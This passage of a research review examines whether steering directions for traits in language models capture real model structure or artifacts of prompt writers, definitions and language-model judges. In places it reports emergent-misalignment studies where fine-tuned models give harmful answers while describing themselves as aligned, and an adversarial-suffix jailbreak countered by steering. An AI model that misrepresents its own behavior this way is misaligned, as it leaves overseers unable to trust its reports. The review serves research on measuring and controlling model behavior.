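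It is also unclear whether these studies found the same "evil" as the pipeline, because they train a model on bad advice, while the pipeline tells it to be evil. Li and colleagues scored four models' answers to 2,000 real user prompts. After training on insecure code, the models gave more evil answers to prompts whose internal representations in the original model were closer to those of the training data. The correlation between this distance and the evil score averaged −0.75. When a system prompt told the original models to be evil, the correlation averaged −0.08.

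They conclude that emergent misalignment is not simply a switch to an evil persona. But the average hides large differences between models. Under the evil prompt, the correlation was +0.69 in Gemma and −0.66 in Olmo, and Olmo's was nearly the same after training. A more direct check would be the cosine between the pipeline's "evil" direction and the toxic persona feature in the same model.

### Different vectors with the same effect

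If two methods give different directions, it is tempting to conclude that at least one of them has missed the trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain why this does not follow. For a small push, the change in a model's scores for the next token is approximately

change in scores ≈ α × J × v

Here J is a matrix that gives the rate at which each score changes with each entry of the activation. If Jw = 0 for some nonzero vector w, then J(v + w) = Jv, so adding w to the direction v doesn't change the output. The same is true of any multiple of w, so infinitely many directions have the same effect as v. Researchers who look only at outputs cannot tell which of these directions the model uses, so the direction is, in statistical terms, *not identifiable*.

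Suppose the later layers of the two-entry model use only the first entry. Steering with (3, 4) then has the same effect as steering with (3, −4), although the cosine between them is −0.28. The choice still matters for projection, because the activation (0, 5) scores 4 along (3, 4) and −4 along (3, −4), so the two directions would give opposite readings of the same text.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They added random vectors at right angles to each trait direction and scored the steered text with existing classifiers. This changed the scores by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, below the 0.2 that researchers often treat as negligible. They also compared the difference in means with the main axis of variation in the same activations. Their cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the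 trait scores they produced differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations in every case.

The mathematical point is sound, but the experiments don't show that models ignore most directions completely. In Qwen, adding the orthogonal vector changed the next-token scores about as much as steering had. The text changed too, although the classifiers gave it a similar trait score. In another test, the differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 standard deviations, even on the same kind of prompts used for extraction. The researchers attribute these differences to noisy classifiers.

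They also based their estimate of how much of the activation space is inert on only 200 prompts. These can cover at most 200 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, so nearly all of the space would have looked unused whatever the model did. They acknowledge that they did not verify that the later layers ignore the dimensions they identified.

Several quite different vectors can raise the same trait score by similar amounts. The low cosines between the "evil" directions from descriptions, dialogues and stories therefore do not rule out a general representation of evil in OLMo-3. Similar benchmark scores also do not show that Feng and colleagues' four prompt writers all found the same direction, and successful steering in both Qwen and Llama does not show that the two models represent the trait in the same way.

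### How independent the sources are

Changing the prompt writer helps most if the new writer would not make the same mistakes. Three of the four writers that Feng and colleagues tested were versions of Qwen2.5, and all of them worked from the same trait definitions. Scherbakov and colleagues gave both story writers the same short description of each contrast, the same instructions and the same two sets of example stories. Agreement between the writers can rule out a quirk of one model, but not an error in the definitions they share.

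Feng and colleagues' definition of "self-interested" shows how such an error could spread. It includes putting one's own goals first, but also being skeptical, being direct and preferring straightforward communication. Any competent writer, human or machine, would therefore put some bluntness into the prompts. The resulting directions could then match across model families because they all capture bluntness, and replacing Claude with Qwen as the prompt writer would not reveal the problem.

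Different language models were also trained on similar text, so they may associate the same traits with each other even without a common definition. Autoencoders trained on ordinary text don't use the definition, but they too reflect patterns in human writing.

Prompts written entirely by people would at least remove the stock phrases of language models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues come close with hand-edited dialogues and stories, but language models wrote the drafts. Participants in Karny and colleagues' user study wrote their own prompts, but the researchers did not use them to extract directions.

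Vetter and colleagues found a related case in which it seemed to matter whether a human or a model wrote the text. They searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated three of their misalignment features, and turned the best matches into training data in two ways. When they only cleaned up the human writing, training on it did not produce coherent misalignment. In Gemma 3 27B, at most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, and 32% were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini instead used each document as inspiration for a new question and answer, misaligned answers in the same model reached 10.4%, and fewer than 10% were incoherent.

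The documents' content still mattered, since machine-written pairs based on random documents produced only 4.0% at the same training setting. But similar content had a much stronger effect when a language model had rewritten it. The difference could be due to the phrasing or to the question-and-answer format, which the web documents did not naturally fit, and the experiment cannot separate the two. The same uncertainty applies to trait directions whose contrasting texts all come from language models.

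## Do the directions predict behavior that the pipeline never described?

Most tests keep the original trait definition and judge, even when they use a new prompt writer or a new kind of text. A stricter test measures behavior that nobody described when building the direction and that researchers can score without a judge, such as how many cards a model turns over in a gambling game.

### Three grades of held-out test

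Researchers call many tests "held out", but they hold out different things:

- **Held-out questions:** the questions are new, but the same writer produced them from the same definition, and the same judge scores the answers. The pipeline's own evaluation half is a test of this kind.
- **Held-out text:** the texts come from a source that played no part in extraction, such as real conversations. Someone still has to decide which texts show the trait, and usually a language model does so with the original definition.
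- **Held-out behavior:** the model does something that played no part in extraction, and a fixed rule turns what it does into a score.

A "sycophancy" direction that actually captures gushing praise would still pass a test on held-out questions. On held-out text, it would pick out fan mail and glowing reviews, and a judge given the same definition of sycophancy might accept many of them as examples. It would predict less well how often a model abandons a correct arithmetic answer when a user objects, which researchers can count with an answer key.

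### Finding concepts in ordinary text

Scherbakov and colleagues tested directions for 1,036 concepts on held-out text by searching chats and web pages. In each top-ranked text, they marked up to five short spans where the direction responded most strongly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b accepted a text if at least one span clearly expressed the concept, and it accepted 49% to 54% of the texts.

The checker saw the names of both opposites and the definition that had shaped the stories, so it could not catch a mistake in that definition. The paper also reports no baseline acceptance rate for random directions or randomly chosen texts. If the checker wrongly accepted one span in ten, a text with five marked spans would pass 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). The real error rate may be far lower, but without a baseline we can't tell how much of the 49% to 54% acceptance rate reflects the directions.

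Two other experiments by Scherbakov and colleagues come closer to testing held-out behavior. One used an attack that adds a string of apparently meaningless characters to a harmful request. An automated search chooses the string to make the model comply. The researchers found the safety-related directions that the string shifted most and steered against them. To measure compliance, they used StrongREJECT, another group's scoring method, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers.

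| Model | Attack without steering | Random directions | Safety directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.527 | 0.377 | 0.079 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.340 | 0.332 | 0.201 |

In Qwen, random directions produced about a third of the reduction, so comparing only against no steering would have overstated the result. The safety directions did much better than random ones in both models. Harmful behavior was not entirely new to the pipeline, since some of the stories had described it, but the attack, the requests and the scoring method all came from outside the pipeline.

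The other experiment used projection to track Qwen3-8B's activations as it worked through 698 science and mathematics questions. Near the end of its reasoning, the activations moved sharply toward confidence if the answer was correct, but not if it was wrong. Correctness does not depend on the pipeline's definitions. However, the paper highlights a few of the 1,036 directions without testing them on new questions, and it covers only one model.

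### Nine ways to build a risk-taking direction

Kocielnik and colleagues have run the most thorough test of held-out behavior so far, in a study of risk-taking. They built a risk-taking direction in nine ways in each of four models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B), then steered the models with each direction. The study therefore tests whether the directions control behavior, not whether projections onto them predict it.

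| Source material | Methods | What the contrast consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 2 | Commands to flip many cards or few; statements of intent to follow a gain-seeking or loss-averse strategy in the game |
| The model's own choices | 2 | Rounds of the game where the model tends to go further, against rounds where it stops early; no instruction about risk |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 3 | People who gamble, invest and play dangerous sports, against people who avoid all three; thrill-seekers against people who like routine; a variant of the persona-vector pipeline using "risk-seeking and bold" |
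| Personality profiles | 2 | Outgoing, imaginative, careless, disagreeable and calm people, against their opposites; no mention of risk |

The descriptions of risk-takers and the personality profiles are both *trait descriptions*. They are the closest to what the pipeline normally uses, and they never mention the games in the test.

In the first game, the Columbia Card Task, the model faces 32 face-down cards. It is told how many are loss cards, how many points each good card earns and how large the penalty is for turning over a loss card, which also ends the round. It chooses in advance how many cards to turn over. In the second, the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a balloon earns money, but the model loses the money if it pumps past an unknown bursting point. It again chooses the number of pumps in advance.

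The models also answered two questionnaires. The Big Five Inventory has 44 self-descriptions, such as "is talkative", and none of them mentions risk. The researchers combined the answers into a risk score based on the finding that people who take more risks tend to be more extraverted and open, and less neurotic, less agreeable and less conscientious. The other questionnaire, DOSPERT, asks how likely the respondent would be to do 30 risky things, such as betting a day's income on a horse race.

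### Scoring choices without a judge

No language model judged the answers. Before writing a token, a model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and Kocielnik and colleagues read their scores from those probabilities. For the card game, the score is

score = log P(more than 16 cards) − log P(16 cards or fewer)

If the model assigns a 20% probability to turning more than 16 cards, the score is log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. At 50%, the score is 0. The direction's effect is the difference between the score when the model is steered toward risk and the score when it is steered away from risk by the same amount.

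The method works better for some tests than others. Valid answers received 98% of the model's probability in the card game and nearly all of it in the questionnaires, but only about 4% in the balloon game, where models rarely begin a response with just a number. The balloon scores are therefore based on a small part of what the model might have written.

An effect counted only if it went the intended way and lay more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of eight random directions. Comparing it with zero would have been too easy a test, because each effect was an average over 20 variations in wording, steered layers and the role given to the model. With that many measurements, even a shift of a fraction of a card would differ reliably from zero.

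### Descriptions changed what models said about themselves

| Source material | Behavior: combinations that beat random | Behavior: median effect | Self-report: combinations that beat random | Self-report: median effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 24 of 32 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
| Own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | – | 1.8 |
| Trait descriptions | 0 of 40 | 0.7 (risk-takers), 0.4 (profiles) | 31 of 40 | 6.6 (risk-takers), 8.9 (profiles) |

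Effects are measured in standard deviations of the random directions' effects. For trait descriptions, five methods, four models and two games give 40 behavioral combinations. Steering toward risk-taking did not make the model gamble more than random steering could in any of them. The same directions did make the model describe itself as more of a risk-taker in 31 of 40 combinations.

Weak steering is an unlikely explanation. For four of the five methods, Kocielnik and colleagues tried strengths from half to eight times the standard one, and the average effect on behavior stayed within the random range at every strength. A few individual effects exceeded that range at high strengths, but they didn't always change behavior in the intended way. At twice the standard strength and above, two of the trait directions made Qwen more cautious in the card game.

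They also put some of the original texts into the system prompt instead of steering. The prompts had a median of 11 times the effect of standard-strength steering, but the balance between changes in behavior and changes in self-report was similar. On a scale where 0.5 means that both moved equally, trait descriptions scored 0.15, so telling a model to act like a thrill-seeker mostly changed its questionnaire answers. Task instructions scored 0.51.

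Directions from the model's own choices had the opposite pattern, with large effects on the games and almost none on the questionnaires. But their 16 successes don't count as a held-out test, because each direction was tested on the game it came from. On the other game, only 7% of the effect remained. With a direction built from balloon choices, steering toward risk rather than away from it made the odds of many pumps about five times higher, but changed the odds of turning many cards by only about 3%.

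These directions may represent how favorable a round is rather than an appetite for risk. A model presumably turns more cards when a round has few loss cards, so the contrast could separate favorable rounds from unfavorable ones. Steering would then make every round look favorable, which would change the choice in that game but have little effect elsewhere.

### Separating risk from large numbers

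Only the task instructions moved both behavior and self-report, and they kept 32% of their effect on behavior after the researchers used twelve control directions to remove surface cues. The researchers extracted one control direction by contrasting "Always choose a large number" with choosing a small one, over unrelated questions such as how many copies to print. Another contrasted turning over many cards with turning over few, without mentioning risk. It shifted the card game by 2.9, compared with 1.9 for the command to take maximum risks.

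Other controls were meant to have no effect and had none. For example, a contrast between 12 cards and 12 boxes, which changes the vocabulary but not the number, stayed within the random range on both games and both questionnaires. This makes it more likely that the loss came from removing quantity cues rather than an arbitrary part of the direction.

The 32% depends on how the results are averaged, and another method that Kocielnik and colleagues report gives 14%. Either way, the remaining effect on behavior was within the random range at every strength tested. Directions from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect after the same treatment.

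The correction may also remove some genuine risk-taking, because in both games taking more risk means choosing a larger number. A game where the riskier option is the smaller number would help separate risk-taking from a tendency to choose larger numbers.

The effects on self-report should be read with similar caution. About 65% of these effects remained after the controls, but some of the personality phrases closely resemble the Big Five questions. The closest matches were about as similar to the questions as those of a control built from the questions. Directions about large quantities also moved the Big Five score about as much as some descriptions of risk-takers did. Part of the 31-of-40 result could therefore be common-method variance.

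### A replication that concerns self-description

If Kocielnik and colleagues had used only the Big Five questionnaire, they could have reported a reproducible finding that directions from trait descriptions increase risk-taking in models from four developers. But that finding would have been about how these models describe themselves, and it would have given no evidence about how they gamble.

Even the questionnaire results matched only partly across models. Steering toward thrill-seeking, or with one of the personality profiles, clearly raised the DOSPERT score in Llama and Ministral but either lowered it or barely changed it in Qwen and OLMo.

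The failure to change behavior was more consistent, occurring in all four models. A shared procedure can also produce a shared failure, for instance by steering at layers that have no influence on the games. Here, directions from the model's own choices changed behavior in every combination at the same layers and strengths, so the choice of layers doesn't explain the failure.

But the trait directions may still represent something. People's answers to different risk questionnaires tend to agree, while their behavior in gambling tasks agrees only weakly with the questionnaires and with their behavior in other tasks. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a large study by Frey and others on this point. A direction could accurately capture the human idea of a risk-taker and still not predict how many cards a model turns. The claim that the directions predict behavior fails, at least for these two games.

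The study also did not test the full pipeline. Its persona-vector variant used fixed prompts and no judge filter, and its questions were written to elicit the Big Five traits. Several were about planning and deadlines, so the bold answers were also the disorganized ones. The study did not include this variant in its tests at higher strengths or with prompts. Questions written about risk, with refusals filtered out, might have produced a direction that affected behavior more. The study covers only one trait and single decisions, so it doesn't show whether directions for sycophancy or malice would fail in the same way.

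### Generosity and forgiveness in games

There is some evidence that the standard recipe can change choices. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) extracted an altruism direction from Qwen2.5-7B, using a GPT-4.1-mini filter and moral dilemmas written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then steered the model while it played six economic games. In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give another player, who has no say. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it.

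GPT-4.1-mini read the amounts from the model's answers, but finding a dollar figure takes much less interpretation than rating altruism. Giving money away was less clearly a held-out behavior, because the pipeline's definition asked for responses that benefit others at a cost to the speaker, and its dilemmas covered charitable giving.

A preference for large numbers could be a confound here too, because the generous choice is the larger number in all three games for which Sun and Zhang report amounts. But that preference would not explain why cooperation also rose in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the model chooses between two options. Sun and Zhang report no comparison with random directions.

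In other games, steering changed the model's words more than its choices. In the Apology Game, the model has cost another player $100 and chooses how much to pay in compensation. Strong steering toward altruism tripled the judge's altruism rating but raised the payment by only 50%.

With a forgiveness direction, the judge's ratings and the model's choices diverged more sharply. The forgiveness ratings rose in all the games tested, but in several of them the model's choices became less forgiving. One was the Trust Game, where any money the model sends to its partner triples and the partner decides how much to return. The model was told that this partner had previously returned nothing. Without steering, it tended to express sympathy for the partner and focus on the possible gain. With strong steering, it wrote about rebuilding confidence but sent only about $30.

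The definition of forgiveness mentioned willingness to restore trust after someone breaks it. The steered answers talked about restoring trust, and the judge rated them higher for it, even though the model trusted its partner with less money. With the ratings alone, Sun and Zhang would have recorded a success. They acknowledge that using GPT-4.1-mini as both trait rater and game judge may make the evaluation circular. They also studied only one model, so their results don't show whether either pattern holds in other families.

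### Misaligned models that describe themselves as aligned

A model's description of itself can also differ from its behavior without steering. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-32B on six kinds of bad output. They showed each copy descriptions of two AI systems, one aligned and one misaligned, and asked which it resembled more. They also asked it 350 questions about sensitive or dangerous subjects, ten times each, and counted the questions for which at least one of the ten answers was harmful.

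| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful worst answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The copies trained on bad security and legal advice were about as harmful as those that called themselves misaligned, but they always chose the aligned description. In another test, the researchers showed each copy one of its own answers beside an answer of the opposite kind and asked which it would be more likely to write. The copy trained on insecure code picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless and 14% when it was clearly harmful.

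The split on the two-description test also appeared in Llama 3.1 70B. The copies trained on financial, sports and medical advice chose the misaligned description 76% to 95% of the time, and the other three chose the aligned one 86% to 99% of the time. So even a mismatch between self-description and behavior can replicate across families.

A language model scored the harmful answers, so this part of the study does not meet the standard of scoring by a fixed rule. Weckauff and colleagues also did not use the persona-vector pipeline. But in a preliminary analysis of activations, they found one direction that tracked harmful behavior and another that tracked self-assessment, and the two were nearly perpendicular in every model they analyzed. Kocielnik and colleagues found a similar separation in their risk-taking study. By adding a direction that changed behavior and subtracting one that changed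 self-report, or the reverse, they made reported and actual risk-taking move in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model.

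## Do the scores hold when other judges or people do the rating?

Most evidence about trait directions consists of scores from a language model, though a fixed rule scored the choices in the gambling games. If the model's scores depend on the choice of judge, a result that replicates in Qwen, Llama and Gemma may only reflect how one judge scores. Researchers have tested this by using other judges and, less often, people.

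### Where the judge comes in

The judge filters the responses that go into the averages, which affects the direction, and later scores the steered answers. Its scores often determine the layer and steering strength too.

The judge usually works from the same definition as the prompt writer. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, for example, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched for the best layer and strength for steering three models toward 20 concepts, such as "humorous" and "evil". They wrote a short description of each concept, then generated the contrastive prompts, the questions and the judge's instructions from that description.

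### Changing only the final judge

Feng and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to score steered answers for ten personality traits at four steering strengths, then had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the same answers. For all 40 combinations of trait and strength, the three judges' average scores were within 3.4 points of each other on a 100-point scale. For "outgoing" at a steering strength of α = 2, the averages were 97.7, 97.1 and 98.0. All three judges' scores also showed little effect from steering toward "self-interested".

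A quirk of GPT-4.1-mini is therefore unlikely to explain the scores. But the new judges scored answers that the old directions had produced, so this test can't reveal a problem with the directions.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers under the sycophancy prompts. Sixty flatter the user, and forty quietly abandon a correct fact. The first entry of an activation rises with flattery and the second with giving in, so the flattering answers average (4, 0), the answers that give in average (0, 4), and the opposite answers average (0, 0). Without a filter, the sycophancy direction is (2.4, 1.6). If the judge rejects thirty of the answers that give in because they don't sound sycophantic, the direction becomes about (3.4, 0.6), which mostly represents flattery. Steering with it makes the model flatter the user, and other judges may well agree that the new answers are sycophantic, but their agreement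 would not correct for the thirty answers left out of the direction.

Judges can also agree on the pattern of scores but not on their level. Robertson and colleagues had three judges score the same 88,000 answers from Gemma 3 27B. The judges largely agreed on which combinations of layer and strength brought out a concept more, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.94. But Gemma 3 12B gave an average score of 59.2, while GPT-4.1-mini gave 47.7 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite gave 40.1.

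A gap of 19 points matters wherever researchers use a fixed cutoff, such as the filter's usual 50 or the baseline of 70 that Zeng and colleagues require of a "natural" trait. With a stricter judge, fewer responses would pass the filter and fewer traits would count as natural. The three judges also agreed on the best layer and strength for only 9 of the 20 concepts, although their best scores for the concepts still correlated at 0.90 or more.

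### When the judge belongs to a family under study

Of those three judges, Gemma 3 12B gave the highest scores, and it was grading another Gemma model. It may give higher scores to models from its own family, which would be a serious problem for cross-family comparisons because the same judge would treat the families differently. But it may simply give high scores to all models. Comparing the three judges on Llama's answers would help distinguish these explanations, but the judge comparison covered only Gemma's answers.

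The 53-trait study has a more direct version of the problem because gpt-oss-20b graded both Qwen3-8B and itself. Zeng and colleagues compared its scores with GPT-4.1-mini's on steered answers from a third model, Qwen2.5-7B. They found that scores for three traits (evil, hallucination and sycophancy) rose and fell similarly under both judges, but they give no measure of agreement.

Comparing the two judges on a third model sensibly avoided self-grading, but it also means the check can't show whether gpt-oss-20b grades itself leniently. If it does, some desirable traits may have reached the cutoff of 70 in gpt-oss-20b but not in Qwen3-8B, and part of the reported difference between the models would come from the judge. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that ruling this out would take an independent judge.

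### Changing the filter as well

Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in both roles and kept the prompts, cutoffs, layers and steering strengths the same. For each of their four traits, the directions obtained with the two judges had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93.

The cosine between the two judges' "evil" directions was 0.994 for character descriptions, 0.983 for stories and 0.928 for dialogues. When the form of text also differed, the cosine was only 0.43 to 0.48, so the form of text affected the direction much more than the judge did.

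This makes sense, because a filter can only select from responses the prompts already produced. Most description pairs had passed GPT-4.1-mini's filter, so a second judge would probably keep many of the same ones. Few dialogue pairs had passed, and the dialogue directions differed the most between judges.

A cosine above 0.9 does not rule out a meaningful change. In the gushing example, the filter removed three quarters of the quiet answers, yet the directions with and without the filter have a cosine of 0.91.

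The steering scores were less stable than the directions. The table shows how much each direction raised the "evil" score, averaged over the three forms of test.

| Source of the direction | GPT-4.1-mini in both roles | DeepSeek-V4-Flash in both roles |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | +12.8 | +14.1 |
| Stories | +12.2 | +13.5 |
| Dialogues | +9.9 | +19.2 |

All three directions worked under both judges, so the main finding holds. But the dialogue direction went from the weakest under one judge to the strongest under the other. The two dialogue directions were quite similar, so the reversal probably comes more from the scoring than from the filter. Chance may also have contributed, because each type of test had only 20 questions.

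A judge might also mistake damaged text for a trait, since steering often makes text less coherent. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this with random directions and with directions computed after randomly swapping the "trait" and "opposite" labels. Neither kind raised the scores appreciably, while the real directions had effects three to ten times as large, so the judge was not simply giving higher scores to disrupted text.

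Some individual scores are still hard to defend. In one example from an early checkpoint of OLMo-3, the prompt asks how Alex would assess an overly optimistic plan. In the steered continuation, someone tells Alex that he has "the greatest potential for achievement". Alex doesn't flatter or agree with anyone, but the judge gave the text 77 out of 100 for sycophancy. One example doesn't show how common such errors are, but we would expect this error from a judge that responds to a glowing tone.

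### Judges that make the same mistakes

A second judge adds less evidence if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two judges decide whether answers are sycophantic, and each is wrong with probability p. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

P(both wrong) = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

If two judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases (0.1²). If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong in 6.4% of cases (0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09).

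The correlation also makes the judges agree more often, but it makes their shared verdicts less reliable. Independent judges would agree on 82% of the answers, and 1.2% of those shared verdicts would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.6, the judges would agree on 93% of the answers, and 6.9% of the shared verdicts would be wrong.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten language-model judges. With that correlation, both judges in the example above would be wrong in 2.9% of cases. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of the comparisons between two systems, one system looked significantly better only if the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors.

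*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that errors are more strongly correlated among models that are accurate or share a developer or underlying architecture. Feng and colleagues chose judges from three companies, which removes the shared developer, but strong models from different companies may still make many of the same mistakes. They are likely to do so with hallucination, because a judge needs to know the facts to notice when an answer invents them, and models trained on similar text probably have similar gaps in their knowledge.

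Language-model judges can share errors with other kinds of automated judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares them with "decision models", a cheaper and faster alternative, on tasks with a written rubric. The two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels, and both tended to give lower grades than the human raters. Possible reasons include an overly literal application of the rubric, a lack of information about the raters' unwritten conventions, and a bias against top grades, but the data can't distinguish between them.

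These studies counted errors against trusted answers. No such answers exist for how sycophantic a response is, so the correlation between judges' errors on trait scores is unknown. A shared rubric probably raises that correlation. If the rubric wrongly counts all praise as sycophancy, every judge that follows it will make the same mistake.

### What people have rated

Human ratings can reveal errors that language models share, which agreement among model judges can't. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) used human ratings as its primary standard for this reason, though it did not extract any trait directions. Three of the pipeline studies also report human ratings, but people rated different things in each.

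| Study | Who rated | What they rated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Two people | Pairs of answers that the judge had scored below 20 and above 70 | Agreed with the judge on 91% of pairs |
| Feng and colleagues | Three experts | 200 answers at four steering strengths | Average correlation of 0.91 with the judge |
| Zeng and colleagues | One psychologist | Whether 17 clinician traits are desirable | Matched the models' defaults on 16 |
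| Contreras | 151 people | 300 unsteered answers from 25 models | Average correlation of 0.51 with three judges |

The pairs in Moskvoretskii and colleagues' check were easy, because the judge's scores for the two answers were at least 50 points apart. Guessing would give 50% agreement, so 91% is good evidence that the judge can recognize clear examples. Agreement was lowest for humor, at 86% to 87%. The check gives little information about answers near the filter's cutoff of 50, where the choice of judge matters most.

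Feng and colleagues chose a wider range of answers. For each of the ten traits, the experts rated 20 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing the steering strength. Their average rating was 3.29, compared with 3.28 from both GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the judges matched the experts' average as well as their ordering. But steering from α = −1 to α = 2 makes some answers extreme, and raters can reach a high correlation by agreeing on those. The questions and rubric also came from an adapted Big Five questionnaire, so the check does not directly test the pipeline's own 0–100 scores.

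The psychologist in Zeng and colleagues' study judged traits rather than answers or directions. Without knowing the steering results, the psychologist marked seven of the clinician traits as desirable and ten as undesirable. All six traits that both models showed by default were among the desirable ones. The exception was an "exploratory stance", which the psychologist considered desirable only in moderation.

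This match is unlikely to be luck, because if the six natural traits had been picked at random from the 17, all six would be among the seven desirable ones only about once in 1,800 tries. But the judge decided which traits the models showed by default, and a judge that scored anything pleasant high and anything unpleasant low could have produced the same match. The result therefore doesn't validate the judge or give evidence about whether the directions capture the traits.

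### Agreement on how models differ

Contreras had people and three AI judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rate ordinary answers from 25 models by 17 developers. No judge rated models from its own company. The people and the judges rated the same five qualities, including "guardedness" (being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests) and "verbosity". These ratings are closer to what a cross-family comparison needs, because any differences came from the models and not from steering.

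The correlation between the human and judge averages for the 25 models ranged from 0.25 for deference to 0.63 for guardedness. This is well below the 0.91 in Feng and colleagues' study, though much of the gap may come from noise in the human ratings. People's agreement on individual answers was only 0.18 to 0.43, where 1 is perfect, and even their averages for whole models had a reliability of only 0.31 to 0.62.

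Noise of this kind limits how well anything can correlate with the human averages. The highest correlation we would expect is the square root of the reliability, which for guardedness is √0.62, or 0.79. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.63 by this limit gives 0.80. The same correction gives 0.78 to 0.95 for three of the other qualities, but only 0.45 for deference (staying within the request and withholding judgment). The judges therefore seem to agree fairly well with people on most of these qualities, although estimates from 25 models are rough.

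One result suggests that the judges share a bias. Contreras also asked the models to describe their own "responsiveness", which covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request. These self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings of the models' behavior but only 0.18 with people's ratings. Differences in length and formatting did not explain the gap. If the gap is real, models and judges may share an idea of a good assistant that people don't fully share. The evidence is weak, since the gap was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04) and Contreras did not correct for testing several qualities.

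The judges also seemed to rely heavily on length when they rated verbosity. Their ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people. Noise explains part of this difference too, because it limits the correlation for human verbosity ratings to about 0.56.

### What people with the same rubric cannot test

The experts in Feng and colleagues' study used the same rubric as the judges. Their agreement with the judges is good evidence that the judges applied the rubric as a person would, but it doesn't show that the rubric describes the right thing.

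Replacing the judge model with people may not change the scores if both use the same definition of the trait. Published definitions of sycophancy differ. Robertson and colleagues define it partly as "emphasizing praise and agreement", while Moskvoretskii and colleagues define it as telling people what they want to hear instead of what is true. An answer that gives a good poem many sincere compliments fits much of the first definition but not the second. People using the first definition might well give that answer a high score, and so might a language model.

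Sun and Zhang's forgiveness experiment, where the steered model wrote about restoring trust but sent its partner less money, is probably a case of this. Careful human raters using the same definition could easily have given the answers the same high scores as the judge.

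## What study design would separate the models' structure from the pipeline's?

Feng and colleagues changed the prompt writer, Moskvoretskii and colleagues changed the judge, and Kocielnik and colleagues changed the source texts and the behavior. Each study shows how much one or two components matter while the rest stay fixed. Researchers would have to vary all the parts in one study to find out how much of a direction's apparent success comes from the models and how much from each part of the pipeline. Such a study is still only a proposal for trait directions, but psychologists, neuroscientists and designers of AI benchmarks already use its main elements.

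### Crossing models with pipelines

In a *crossed design*, researchers test every combination of the things they vary. Here those would be the model, the prompt writer, the trait definition, the judge and the behavior. Five models and three versions of everything else give 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 405, combinations. Each combination yields a score, such as how much steering toward sycophancy raises the rate at which a model abandons correct answers. The score is a sum:

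score = average + model + writer + definition + judge + behavior + interactions + noise

The "writer" term is the amount that one writer's prompts add to the score in every model. An interaction is an amount that only a particular combination adds, for example if Claude's prompts suit Qwen unusually well. Five factors have 26 possible interactions.

A replication that reruns one pipeline on new model families changes only the model. Anything the writer's prompts add to the extracted direction in every family then looks like a trait the models share, and any effect of the writer's prompts that varies with the model looks like a difference between families.

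The full design takes less work than 405 separate runs. The responses depend only on the model, the writer and the definition, so researchers need to generate only 45 sets. They can then filter each set separately with three judges to get 135 directions, and test each direction on three behaviors.

### How far a result generalizes

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational tests, uses crossed designs to estimate how much each term varies. Researchers can then calculate how much a result would change with other raters or questions. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) similarly treats language models and prompts as samples from larger sets.

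*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) applied the theory to 350,000 judgments from benchmarks on which a language model grades AI systems. Some of the error in comparing two systems comes from questions that happen to suit one of them, and this error shrinks as researchers add questions. Error from judges that happen to favor one system shrinks only as researchers add judges. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat questions, two judges with 30 questions reached the same reliability, 0.75, as one judge with 77 questions. A single judge could not reach 0.80 with any number of questions.

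The prompt writer also affects the result. Using four thousand questions instead of the usual forty would reduce the noise from individual questions, but if one model wrote them all from one definition, its interpretation of the trait would influence the result as much as before.

Rerunning the same pipeline does not reveal this kind of error either. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) simulated a judge that always gives the same score for the same instructions, so repeating the test would make the judge look perfect. Scoring 210 responses under three wordings of the instructions revealed how much the wording affected the scores, at least on average over 200 simulations.

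### Treating one set of prompts as all possible prompts

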